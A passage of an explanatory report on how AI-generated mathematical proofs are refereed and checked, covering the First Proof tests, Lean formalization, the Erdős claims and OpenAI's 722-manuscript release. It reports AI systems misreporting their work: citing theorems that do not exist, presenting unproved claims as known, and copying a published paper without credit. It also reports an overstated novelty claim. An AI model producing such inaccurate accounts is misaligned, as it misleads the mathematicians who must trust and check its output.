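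Formalization can also support a rejection. Fukui, a psychiatrist without mathematical training, submitted a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought that claimed proofs of this problem nearly always contain an error, so declined to look for one and suggested using Lean. With AI help, Fukui formalized the argument up to its last step and found that this step assumed a claim the manuscript hadn't proved. The claim is still unproved, and the whole result depends on it. The reviewer was right to suspect an error, but based that suspicion on earlier attempts at the problem rather than on anything in the manuscript.

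In the two cases where formalization revealed faulty proofs in human-written papers, the main theorems still held. The earlier readers were right to believe the theorems but too lenient about the written arguments. Whether accepting such a proof counts as a grading error depends on the grading standard, since many referees accept a gap that they expect an expert to fill.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often accepted proofs are wrong, because people choose to formalize proofs that are important, doubtful or suited to Lean, and they are more likely to report a gap than a check that found no problems.

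### Whether informal proofs still need graders

In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda (2026) argues that researchers who measure how well models grade informal proofs are studying the wrong problem. Miranda mainly criticizes the benchmark by Gonzalez and colleagues, for which experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking proofs.

Miranda's alternative starts by translating the theorem into a faithful formal statement. A model then searches for a formal proof, and the kernel checks it without relying on a model's judgment, whereas several model graders can all make the same mistake. A judge would only have to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one. Miranda considers this the hard part and expects finding the proof to be easier.

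This is a strong argument when the question is whether a new theorem is true. Enomoto's reviewers agreed with each other and were wrong, and more reviews by the same models might have missed the same gaps. Checking a statement also usually takes less work than checking a long proof.

However, the proposal only works for proofs that someone can formalize. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Mathlib covers most undergraduate mathematics but only parts of the graduate curriculum and selected research topics. For subjects outside it, the translator must first write the definitions, and someone must check them. One attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

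Formalization is still incomplete in theoretical computer science. Chen and colleagues report that 22 of the 121 problems from that field in OpenAI's collection had no complete Lean verification. Their agent has since completed the verification for three of them. On a benchmark of 143 statements from the same field, nearly all of the agent's translations compiled, but only about 57% to 62% were faithful. Miranda's proposal would leave a proof without the verdict it needs if nobody has managed to formalize it.

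Formalizing proofs takes less and less work. In February 2026, Taylor and a colleague began using language models to formalize their joint papers, and they finished two within a month. More than a dozen mathematicians in their field have since done the same. Taylor found that after about ten hours of classes, he could confidently check that the formal versions of his own papers were correct.

Formalizing a proof is still far more expensive than having a model grade it. Enomoto's model ran continuously for eight days on one paper, whereas the cheapest grader in Grayzel's study cost about a sixth of a cent per olympiad proof. Miranda says that running the kernel is nearly free, but someone first has to produce a formal proof for it to check.

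A third objection would apply even if formalization were effortless and always succeeded. In Miranda's proposal, the model can write the formal proof from the statement alone, so the informal proof does not affect the verdict. An examiner using this method would give full marks to a student who stated a true theorem and wrote only "obvious" as the proof. The method would also be a poor reward for training a model to write readable proofs, because every attempt at a true theorem would earn the same mark.

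A formal proof can be used to grade the text itself only if it follows the student's steps, as it does in LeanSide. Someone must then judge informally whether each step was translated faithfully. This task is narrower than grading the whole proof, but the models that did it for LeanSide altered almost a fifth of the wrong steps.

Fukui makes a more limited claim than Miranda's. Once people have agreed on a formal statement and its assumptions, a kernel can check correctness in place of the referee. People must still choose the statement and, afterwards, understand why the theorem is true. A readable proof matters for that understanding, and Lean can't check readability.

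## Expert refereeing of AI proofs in the First Proof tests

Specialists have to read an AI-written research proof until someone formalizes it. First Proof, a series of tests on unpublished research problems, tried three ways to organize this in 2026: open discussion in February, journal-style refereeing in June and numerical marks in October.

### February: answers without appointed graders

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less and had never made the proofs public. They gave the public about a week to try the questions, then released their solutions on February 13. They had no formal marking scheme and said ten questions were too few for a benchmark. Grading the attempts would take more than an answer key, because a question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples.

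Mathematicians discussed the submitted solutions on a message board. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". In some cases they also couldn't tell how much of the work people had done.

Verdicts from this round were provisional. OpenAI reported in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that, based on expert feedback, five of its ten attempts had a high chance of being correct, and that several others were still under review. It first thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. The round had no appointed referees, so nobody had to settle the remaining cases.

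### June: four systems and 30 referees

For the second round, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves, so they could be nearly certain that no human had helped. One system was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to write, check and revise a proof. The four systems produced 39 submissions rather than 40 because errors at OpenAI's end stopped one harness, ProofCouncil, from answering Problem 6.

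Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each submission two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. Referees could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgments. Their reports compare the submissions with the human solutions, so the referees seem to have had reference solutions, which graders of open problems lack.

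The referees used the four ratings described in the first section. The editors required them to give any comprehensible, correct proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. "Essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" both counted as passing. The table, compiled from the verdicts in *First Proof Second Batch*, shows how each system did.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
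|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that passed. Momus's developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted its run, so its result may understate what it can do. ProofCouncil's four cheapest answers, at $36 to $86 each, all passed. The referees rejected its most expensive one, which cost $951.

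The organizers published the cost of the models but not the referees' hours. If all 30 referees worked eight hours on each of the two days, they spent about 480 hours, or 12 hours per submission. That would be four to six hours per report. Journal referees typically spend eight to ten, but their papers are often much longer than the 12 pages allowed here. An answer from GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12, so checking it almost certainly cost far more than producing it.

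### How often the referees disagreed

The editors' summaries make clear what each referee recommended for 24 of the 39 submissions. The referees agreed on 22 of these. On the other two they differed by one level, but not on whether the submission passed. For the remaining 15, the summaries give the editors' verdict and some comments, but not what each referee recommended. The rate of disagreement is therefore between 5% (2 of 39) and 44% (17 of 39).

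In one split, two referees agreed that ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1, in computability theory, was correct, but they disagreed about its exposition. One recommended minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other rated the answer essentially flawless despite a misleading sketch of the strategy, because the proof didn't depend on the sketch. The second split, which the next subsection describes, was over how serious a missing step was.

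None of the known disagreements between referees was about citations. For example, all three referees of Moonshot's answer to Problem 1 recommended minor revisions because it failed to cite closely related work. Doubts about correctness sometimes disappeared on closer reading. A referee of Moonshot's answer to Problem 2 found one step unclear, but the step turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

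The editors read the reports and gave each submission a single verdict. In the two known cases where the reports disagreed, the editors chose the lower recommendation, but two cases are too few to show that they followed a rule.

These referees agreed more closely than the mathematicians who split over the unjustified swap of a limit and an integral. But they had a written rule about correct proofs, worked in the same building and could compare a submission with a known solution. Many of the failures were also easy to recognize. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4 cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed this.

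Other errors were harder to see. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 5, on random processes, cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, and the exceptions it ignored were the whole difficulty. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing this error, but all three referees recommended rejection.

### A proof that depends on one unproved claim

The referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 or ask for major revisions. The problem, set by Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, concerns a kind of symmetry. For example, in three-dimensional space, we can swap each line through the origin with the plane perpendicular to it. Swapping twice restores the original, and the swap reverses containment, so if a line lies in a plane, the plane's partner lies in the line's partner.

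Matroids generalize such arrangements of lines and planes, and some matroids have a similar swap. The problem is whether this swap always extends to a larger collection of objects called tropical linear spaces, and the answer is yes. These spaces are built from flat pieces and behave in some ways like ordinary lines and planes.

Each tropical linear space is described by a list of numbers that must meet certain conditions. In the simplest interesting case, the list has one number for each pair chosen from 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding the numbers for 12 and 34, for 13 and 24, and for 14 and 23 gives three sums, and the smallest must occur at least twice. Sums of 0, 0 and 1 are therefore allowed, but 0, 1 and 1 are not. Further conditions determine whether one space lies inside another. Anyone who constructs new spaces from a formula has to show that the resulting numbers meet all these conditions.

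Before the test, Payne and Wang predicted that this would be the hard part. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of seeing that the answer is yes and constructing the extended swap, but only a 40–50% chance of verifying it clearly and correctly.

ProofCouncil gives a formula in its proof and claims that it describes a "flag of valuated matroids", roughly a chain of tropical linear spaces, each inside the next. It presents this claim as a known fact and cites two works, but one proves it only in a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees knew of no proof in the literature. They thought the claim was probably true and, after a lot of thought, had some ideas for proving it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

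So the referees agreed on the fault but rated the proof differently. "Major revisions" meant that the strategy had a flaw that would take significant work to fix, and "reject" meant that the strategy was not clearly salvageable. A proof that depends on a plausible but unproved claim fits both descriptions, and the editors rejected this one.

They were more generous to GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 10, which also left its central lemmas unproved and cited a paper without explaining how to apply it. All three referees recommended major revisions, though one placed the answer between that and rejection. The editors had given referees a test for telling minor from major revisions, but *First Proof Second Batch* describes no similar test for major revisions and rejection. Pass rates don't depend on that boundary, but anyone using the ratings as partial credit would have to treat it with caution.

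### The same proofs before a model critic

ProofCouncil has its own model grader, the critic, which reads each draft and can send it back for revision. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) compared the critic's verdicts with the referees' and found that the critic had accepted the flawed answer to Problem 8.

The team later asked GPT-5.5 Pro to grade that answer in stages. Given only the submission, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions, which would have been a pass. After seeing the human solution, it recommended major revisions instead. After reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim had no proof and no support in the cited works, but this is weak evidence of skill because the reports already contained that finding. The change after it saw the human solution is more informative, since it suggests that a reference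 solution helps a model judge how serious a gap in a research proof is.

On Problem 3, the critic rejected every version of ProofCouncil's answer, but all three referees recommended minor revisions. The problem asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the inequality for some smaller values, such as 1/4 and 2/7. The referees judged these results correct and new. A grader who took the question literally could justifiably reject the answer because it leaves many values open, but so does the human solution, which proves the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

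Problem 10 shows the value of a critic that has not seen earlier drafts. The critic that had followed them accepted the proof seven times, and each time a new copy of the critic rejected it. The referees also found the final version incomplete.

### October: three separate marks

In June, a single rating covered correctness, writing and citations. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2 adapted a published paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, and kept its labels, but never cited it. The editors thought a journal would probably reject such a paper immediately if a person had submitted it. Because the mathematics was correct, the answer got "minor revisions", the same rating as the answer to Problem 1 that had a few awkward sentences.

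This was an extreme case of a common fault. Referees found missing or incorrect citations in at least 23 of the 39 submissions. These can also hide mathematical faults, as they did in Problem 8, so a referee who ignored the references could miss a gap in the proof.

For the third round, about 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), they again graded blind, but gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. A correct proof that copies its main idea without credit can now get a high mark for correctness and a low one for attribution.

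The new marks show that correct answers can still have inadequate citations or poor exposition. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but the referees considered the citations adequate in only seven of its answers, and about a third of its answers had a negative average mark for exposition. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, solved seven problems, and the referees considered the citations adequate in four of its answers.

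### Why a wrong answer cost more than a blank

Correctness marks ran from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and a submission counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. A system that declined a problem scored 0 for it. First Proof (2026) says it introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

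Suppose, for simplicity, that a correct proof scores 1, an incorrect one −1 and a blank 0. If a system's proof has probability p of being correct, submitting it scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which beats a blank only if p is more than 1/2. In June a rejected answer was penalized no more than a missing one, so submitting a proof with a low p could not hurt a system's result, even though two or three experts then had to read it.

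Siege, which Anthropic built around its model Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and was the only system known to have declined any. In June no system had declined a problem, although several submitted answers that they described as partial. It's hard to say how much of this change came from the penalty, because Siege had not taken part in June and might have been just as cautious under the old rules.

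| System | Main model | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Most people quote the number of correct answers, which does not include the penalty. By that count, MerLean beats Siege 4 to 3. If every correct answer scored 1 and every other submission −1, Siege would have 3 − 2 = 1 point and MerLean 4 − 6 = −2. A developer who cares only about the count still has an incentive to submit ten answers. Siege's caution was also far from perfect, since two of the five answers it submitted scored below 0.5.

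ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, so each of the harness's two additional correct answers cost over $900. But MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than the model did alone. Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run, and every answer it submitted contained major errors.

Another system's score of nine on the same problems is not comparable with ProofCouncil's. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes this system, which its developers ran themselves, lifting the time limit for two problems. A language model then compared the recorded results with the published answers. The developers say that these grades are not reviews of the proofs, so a correct conclusion with a gap in its argument could count as solved.

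### What ten problems can show

Adding the results of the three rounds together would mix different measurements. In February people could help the models, and nobody assigned formal grades. In June a proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions, and in October it passed if its average score was at least 0.5. The permitted length of the human proofs rose from about five pages to eight and then 12. The June organizers had tested candidate problems on several models and chose ten that none of those models had solved, so a score on that set depends partly on which models they used to select it.

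Comparisons between rounds have the same difficulty. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. OpenAI's model went from five to seven. ProofCouncil went from six to nine, which is an increase of two only if it is credited with the June problem it lost to technical errors. The increases could reflect better models, easier problems or both.

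With only ten problems, the success rates within a round are also uncertain. If we treat the problems as a random sample, nine correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, and seven with a rate from 35% to 93%. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra must have differed on either two or four problems. If coin tosses had decided those problems, ProofCouncil would have led by at least this much 25% of the time with two problems and 31% with four. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for its lead over Humanize, because coin tosses would give ProofCouncil all nine of the problems on which they differed only once in 512 attempts.

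Having two or three referees makes the verdict on each proof more reliable, but the number of problems is still small. All the referees can also miss the same error, and may well do so if they share a specialty and a reference solution.

The anonymity was also imperfect. One referee of Problem 2 complained that a submission cited other papers but not "mine", which revealed that the referee had written the missing paper and set the problem. A problem's author is well placed to find mistakes, but may also be harder on an answer that borrows without credit. The separate marks in October should at least keep such complaints out of the correctness score.

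## How AI solutions to open problems were checked in 2025 and 2026

The First Proof referees could compare each answer with a human solution. An open problem has no known human solution, and usually nobody has appointed referees to check an AI system's answer. In 2025 and 2026, mathematicians checked such answers by searching for earlier proofs, repeating a calculation, reading the argument or running Lean, depending on what the result allowed.

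### Searching the earlier literature

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved 10 of them and made progress on 11 more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers and had not proved anything new. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised their own.

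The mathematics was probably correct, since it came from the literature, but the claim that it was new was false. Checking the proofs line by line would not have revealed this. Terence Tao and other mathematicians took the episode as a sign that AI is useful, which is fair, because finding a forgotten solution saves other people from looking for one.

A newly written proof can also turn out to solve a problem that was already solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes proofs of several Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro produced in January 2026 and another AI system, Aristotle, formalized in Lean. Some of the problems already had solutions. Problem 397, for instance, had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, so someone still has to search the literature. Even a thorough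 search can miss a paper, so finding nothing doesn't prove that the result is new.

### Repeating the calculation

Some results are easy to check even if they were hard to find. In July 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches areas or volumes near each point. In this example, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original. In the example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x − y², y) does this.

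A counterexample needs a constant determinant and two different points with the same image, since a map that sends two points to the same place cannot be undone. The map from (x, y) to (x², y) sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but it is not a counterexample because its determinant, 2x, is not constant.

Alpöge's map has three variables and degree 7. To check it, a reader differentiates three formulas, expands the determinant to see that every term containing a variable cancels, and substitutes two points. A computer algebra program can do all this. Liu reports that a verification in Isabelle, another proof assistant, followed within a day. The example also settles every higher dimension, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case, which Liu says interests experts most, is still open.

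The same approach works for Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. In August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues, with Claude's help, announced matrices for all 12 sizes below 2,000 that had no known example. The smallest has 668 rows. A reader can check it without knowing how Claude helped to find it, by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows and confirming that each pair agrees in 334 places.

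### Reading by specialists

Calculation cannot settle a claim about infinitely many cases without an argument that covers them all. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

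In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points, using a construction from algebraic number theory. Counting distances in a few examples could not confirm the disproof, because small sets of points are compatible with the conjecture. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, which is useful extra evidence that the conjecture is false.

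The text that specialists approve may differ from the one the model wrote. A commenter in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) quotes a description of the published argument as "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized". The specialists' approval is excellent evidence that Erdős's conjecture is false, but weaker evidence that the model's original proof was sound, because people who rewrite an argument tend to fill its gaps.

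Experts also graded the work of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, then checks and revises them before the experts see them. In the first round of First Proof, a majority of the assessors accepted Aletheia's answers to six of the ten questions. A majority rule can conceal a serious objection because a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one, whereas a journal editor would normally want an answer to the dissenting referee.

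In a separate study of 700 Erdős problems, Aletheia solved four open ones without human help, or about 0.6% of the total. Tao has pointed out that announcements of AI successes often omit the number of problems attempted. Four solutions from 700 attempts are much weaker evidence of a system's ability than four from five. A low success rate is also a reason to be more suspicious of each claimed solution, because a grader's precision is lower when few of the proofs are valid.

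### A Lean proof examined by the community

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, except some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced.

Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, so an ordinary paper would have met a lot of suspicion. Alpöge posted only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, his attempts to get a readable version from Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages.

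Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT and then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon compiled the code. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They went through the four questions that Buzzard had proposed for AI-written Lean files eight days earlier. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein finished his own checks the same day and describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

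| Question | Lean and Mathlib communities | Rubinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts had already vetted | Explains in words what the five main theorems mean |
| Does the code compile? | Yes, for dozens of people, who all got the same exported proof | Yes, all 175,187 files |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two comparison tools found an exact match | The five theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms |
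| Could a bug in the checker have let it through? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it | Lean's kernel and a second, independently written one accepted it |

The third check matters because a changed definition could go unnoticed in 17 million lines. If some file redefined the zeta function as a simpler function, a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" could be true without settling the actual conjecture. The community therefore wrote a short file that takes the statement directly from Mathlib, without using any of Alpöge's code, and compared that statement with the one he had proved. For the fourth check, two of the independent checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

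The joint statement covers the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge also proved the generalized version, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Rubinstein's five theorems include the generalized version.

Checking took a day partly because nobody had to follow the argument. To help people study it, Rubinstein used three AI systems to draft a guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It reduces the inequality to 13 further claims but proves none of them outright. So two days after the release, a number theorist could read how the proof ends but had to rely on Lean for most of what comes before.

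A human proof of the generalized hypothesis appeared the same day and was received very differently. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems with the help of AI models. These reports alone don't establish that any of the problems is fatal, but they are an example of models helping people find possible faults in a long informal proof faster than an expert could read it.

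### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

The cases so far each involved one result that many people were eager to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, grouped into 372 "families" that each deal with one problem. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as the work of an internal OpenAI model, with Lean proofs for many of the results and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

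OpenAI released the files with a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release. OpenAI withdrew the first manuscripts less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Published accounts of the release give different totals, mostly because they count different things on different dates. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the fullest early figures.

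| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 722 | Manuscripts in the first release | Retraction Watch, 8 October |
| 372 | Problem families | Leech and colleagues, 10 October |
| 377 | Results | Quanta Magazine, 20 November |
| 42%, or about 156 | Families with a complete Lean proof | Leech and colleagues, 10 October |
| About half | Manuscripts unverified at release | Liu, November |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code | Buzzard, 12 November |

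The 42% is the share of families with a Lean proof, and "about half" is the share of manuscripts without verification, so the two are roughly consistent. Buzzard's 290 is much larger than 156, but OpenAI had promised to keep adding Lean files, and a family can contain more than one theorem. The extra five results in Quanta's count could be later additions or could come from dividing the families differently.

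OpenAI also reported attempting about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families are 9% of the total. But Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of the families, or about 234, which is 6% of the problems attempted. Families with a complete Lean proof on 10 October made up 4%. The 9% and 6% figures include unchecked proofs, and the 4% figure leaves out valid proofs that nobody had formalized, so none of them is a true success rate. At that point nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, and Buzzard later found that around 38 of the 290 did not state the paper's main theorem.

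### How one sign broke three papers

In one manuscript, the model used +1 where the sign should have been −1. This invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. None of the three had a Lean proof. One of them was about Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, which are test cases for the Hodge conjecture.

A simpler example shows how one sign can invalidate a proof. Suppose a symmetry turns a nonzero object x into s·x, where s is +1 or −1, and the proof needs a nonzero object that the symmetry leaves unchanged. A common trick is to average x with its image, which gives (x + s·x)/2. If s is +1, the average is x, and the proof can continue. If s is −1, the average is 0, and the proof fails. If a second paper starts from the nonzero object supposedly constructed in the first, its proof fails too, even if every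 later step is correct.

Checking the dependent papers separately would therefore not have been enough. Many human and machine graders assume that cited results are true and check only that the author applies them properly, so they could have passed both papers.

Other results in the release have the same kind of dependence. Leech and colleagues note that the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers relies on two other new results from the release, which were unconfirmed when they wrote. A mistake in either result could invalidate the proof, even if the 62-page paper presenting it contains no mistakes.

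### What the withdrawals say about the error rate

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but the true share of papers with fatal errors could be far higher, because errors lead to withdrawals only after somebody finds them, which takes time. The mathematician Henry Wilton, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), expected that checking and digesting just the proofs he cared about would take months.

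We can't estimate how many of the manuscripts were wrong from the three withdrawals without knowing how many papers people had read. Suppose that 400 of the manuscripts had no Lean proof. If 40 of these contained a fatal error, readers who thoroughly checked 30 on the first day would expect to find three bad papers. If only four did, readers would have to check 300 to expect to find three. The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

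OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. Counting these 14 with the three withdrawn papers would therefore mix fatal errors with minor ones. Leech and colleagues consider repairs of this kind normal in frontier mathematics.

Later checks have found more mistakes. Liu's group built OSVerify, in which one AI agent flags possible errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. They ran it on 11 of OpenAI's manuscripts and found mistakes in every one, although the main conclusions still held. If those 11 are typical, most of the unformalized papers need corrections and far fewer need withdrawing. But the sample is small, and the people who assessed the tool also built it.

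The most celebrated result to have grown more secure was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It came with a Lean proof, which an outside group replicated. In November, Alpöge proved by a different method that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, which implies the weaker result.

Most of the release has had less scrutiny. For example, *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 of the families for new mathematical techniques but leaves the validity of those techniques for later study.

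### Who pays for the checking

A journal referee spends about eight to ten hours on a report. At that rate, one report on each of the 722 manuscripts would take 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is probably too low, because the paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis alone has 199 pages. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost OpenAI between $100 and $1,000 in computing, so paying someone to read a proof carefully could easily cost more than generating it.

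Many mathematicians objected to being handed this work. In its *Statements* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), founded in September 2026, called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Wilton complained that OpenAI had bypassed the journals, which would have organized some of the checking. He also wrote that the company had not disclosed its failure rate or how it chose the problems. The complaint about the failure rate is only partly right, since OpenAI did report the approximate number of attempts.

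An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI helped to assemble had already asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but not this request. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI defended the tests as necessary for developing tools that will speed up mathematics and other sciences. After the withdrawals, a spokesperson said that OpenAI welcomed scrutiny, would correct errors promptly and would withdraw papers it could not fix, as with any research manuscript.

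That comparison leaves out scale. An author who posts one flawed preprint takes up the time of a few specialists, and usually spent longer writing it than they spend reading it. OpenAI's Lean proofs are a better answer because computers can do much of the checking, but they covered fewer than half of the families at first. The company also promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, but these may not help with less exciting papers.

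Later in October, OpenAI changed its approach. Before announcing three more results, it gave the work to expert "shepherds" to complete, according to Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. This puts someone in charge of each result from the start, but experts still have to do the reading, and it's hard to see how the plan could work for hundreds of papers at a time.

### Whether a Lean certificate is enough

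Some mathematicians accept that a result with a Lean proof is true but don't think this means the problem is solved. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He would not say he *knows* a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. He objects to treating OpenAI's problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians had a chance to examine them.

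One reply is that mathematicians already rely heavily on authority. Most use published theorems without reading the proofs, often trusting one referee who checked part of the paper. A Lean proof that several independent programs have accepted is much stronger evidence than such a review that a theorem is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the Riemann proof without claiming to understand it.

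Friedman's stronger point is that mathematicians learn from a proof by doubting it. A reader who looks for flaws in a proof discovers which assumptions matter and where else the idea might work, and can learn none of this from a certificate. Twenty-five Fields medalists had made a related complaint in September. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that they warned of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics, and TechSpot describes their worry that a rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of research.

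The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lean can settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and almost everyone agrees that understanding why it is true will take longer. Alpöge himself wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and expected others to simplify it quickly. By 25 November, Rubinstein was checking a shortened version.

A certificate can also mislead someone who wants to learn from the accompanying paper. Torres describes a study of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In it, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so Lean's acceptance of its proof is no reason to trust the paper's argument. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written proof.

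### Credit for earlier work

Lean also cannot check whether a proof credits the people whose ideas it uses. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model, all with Lean certificates. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that specialists complained about two of the results within days.

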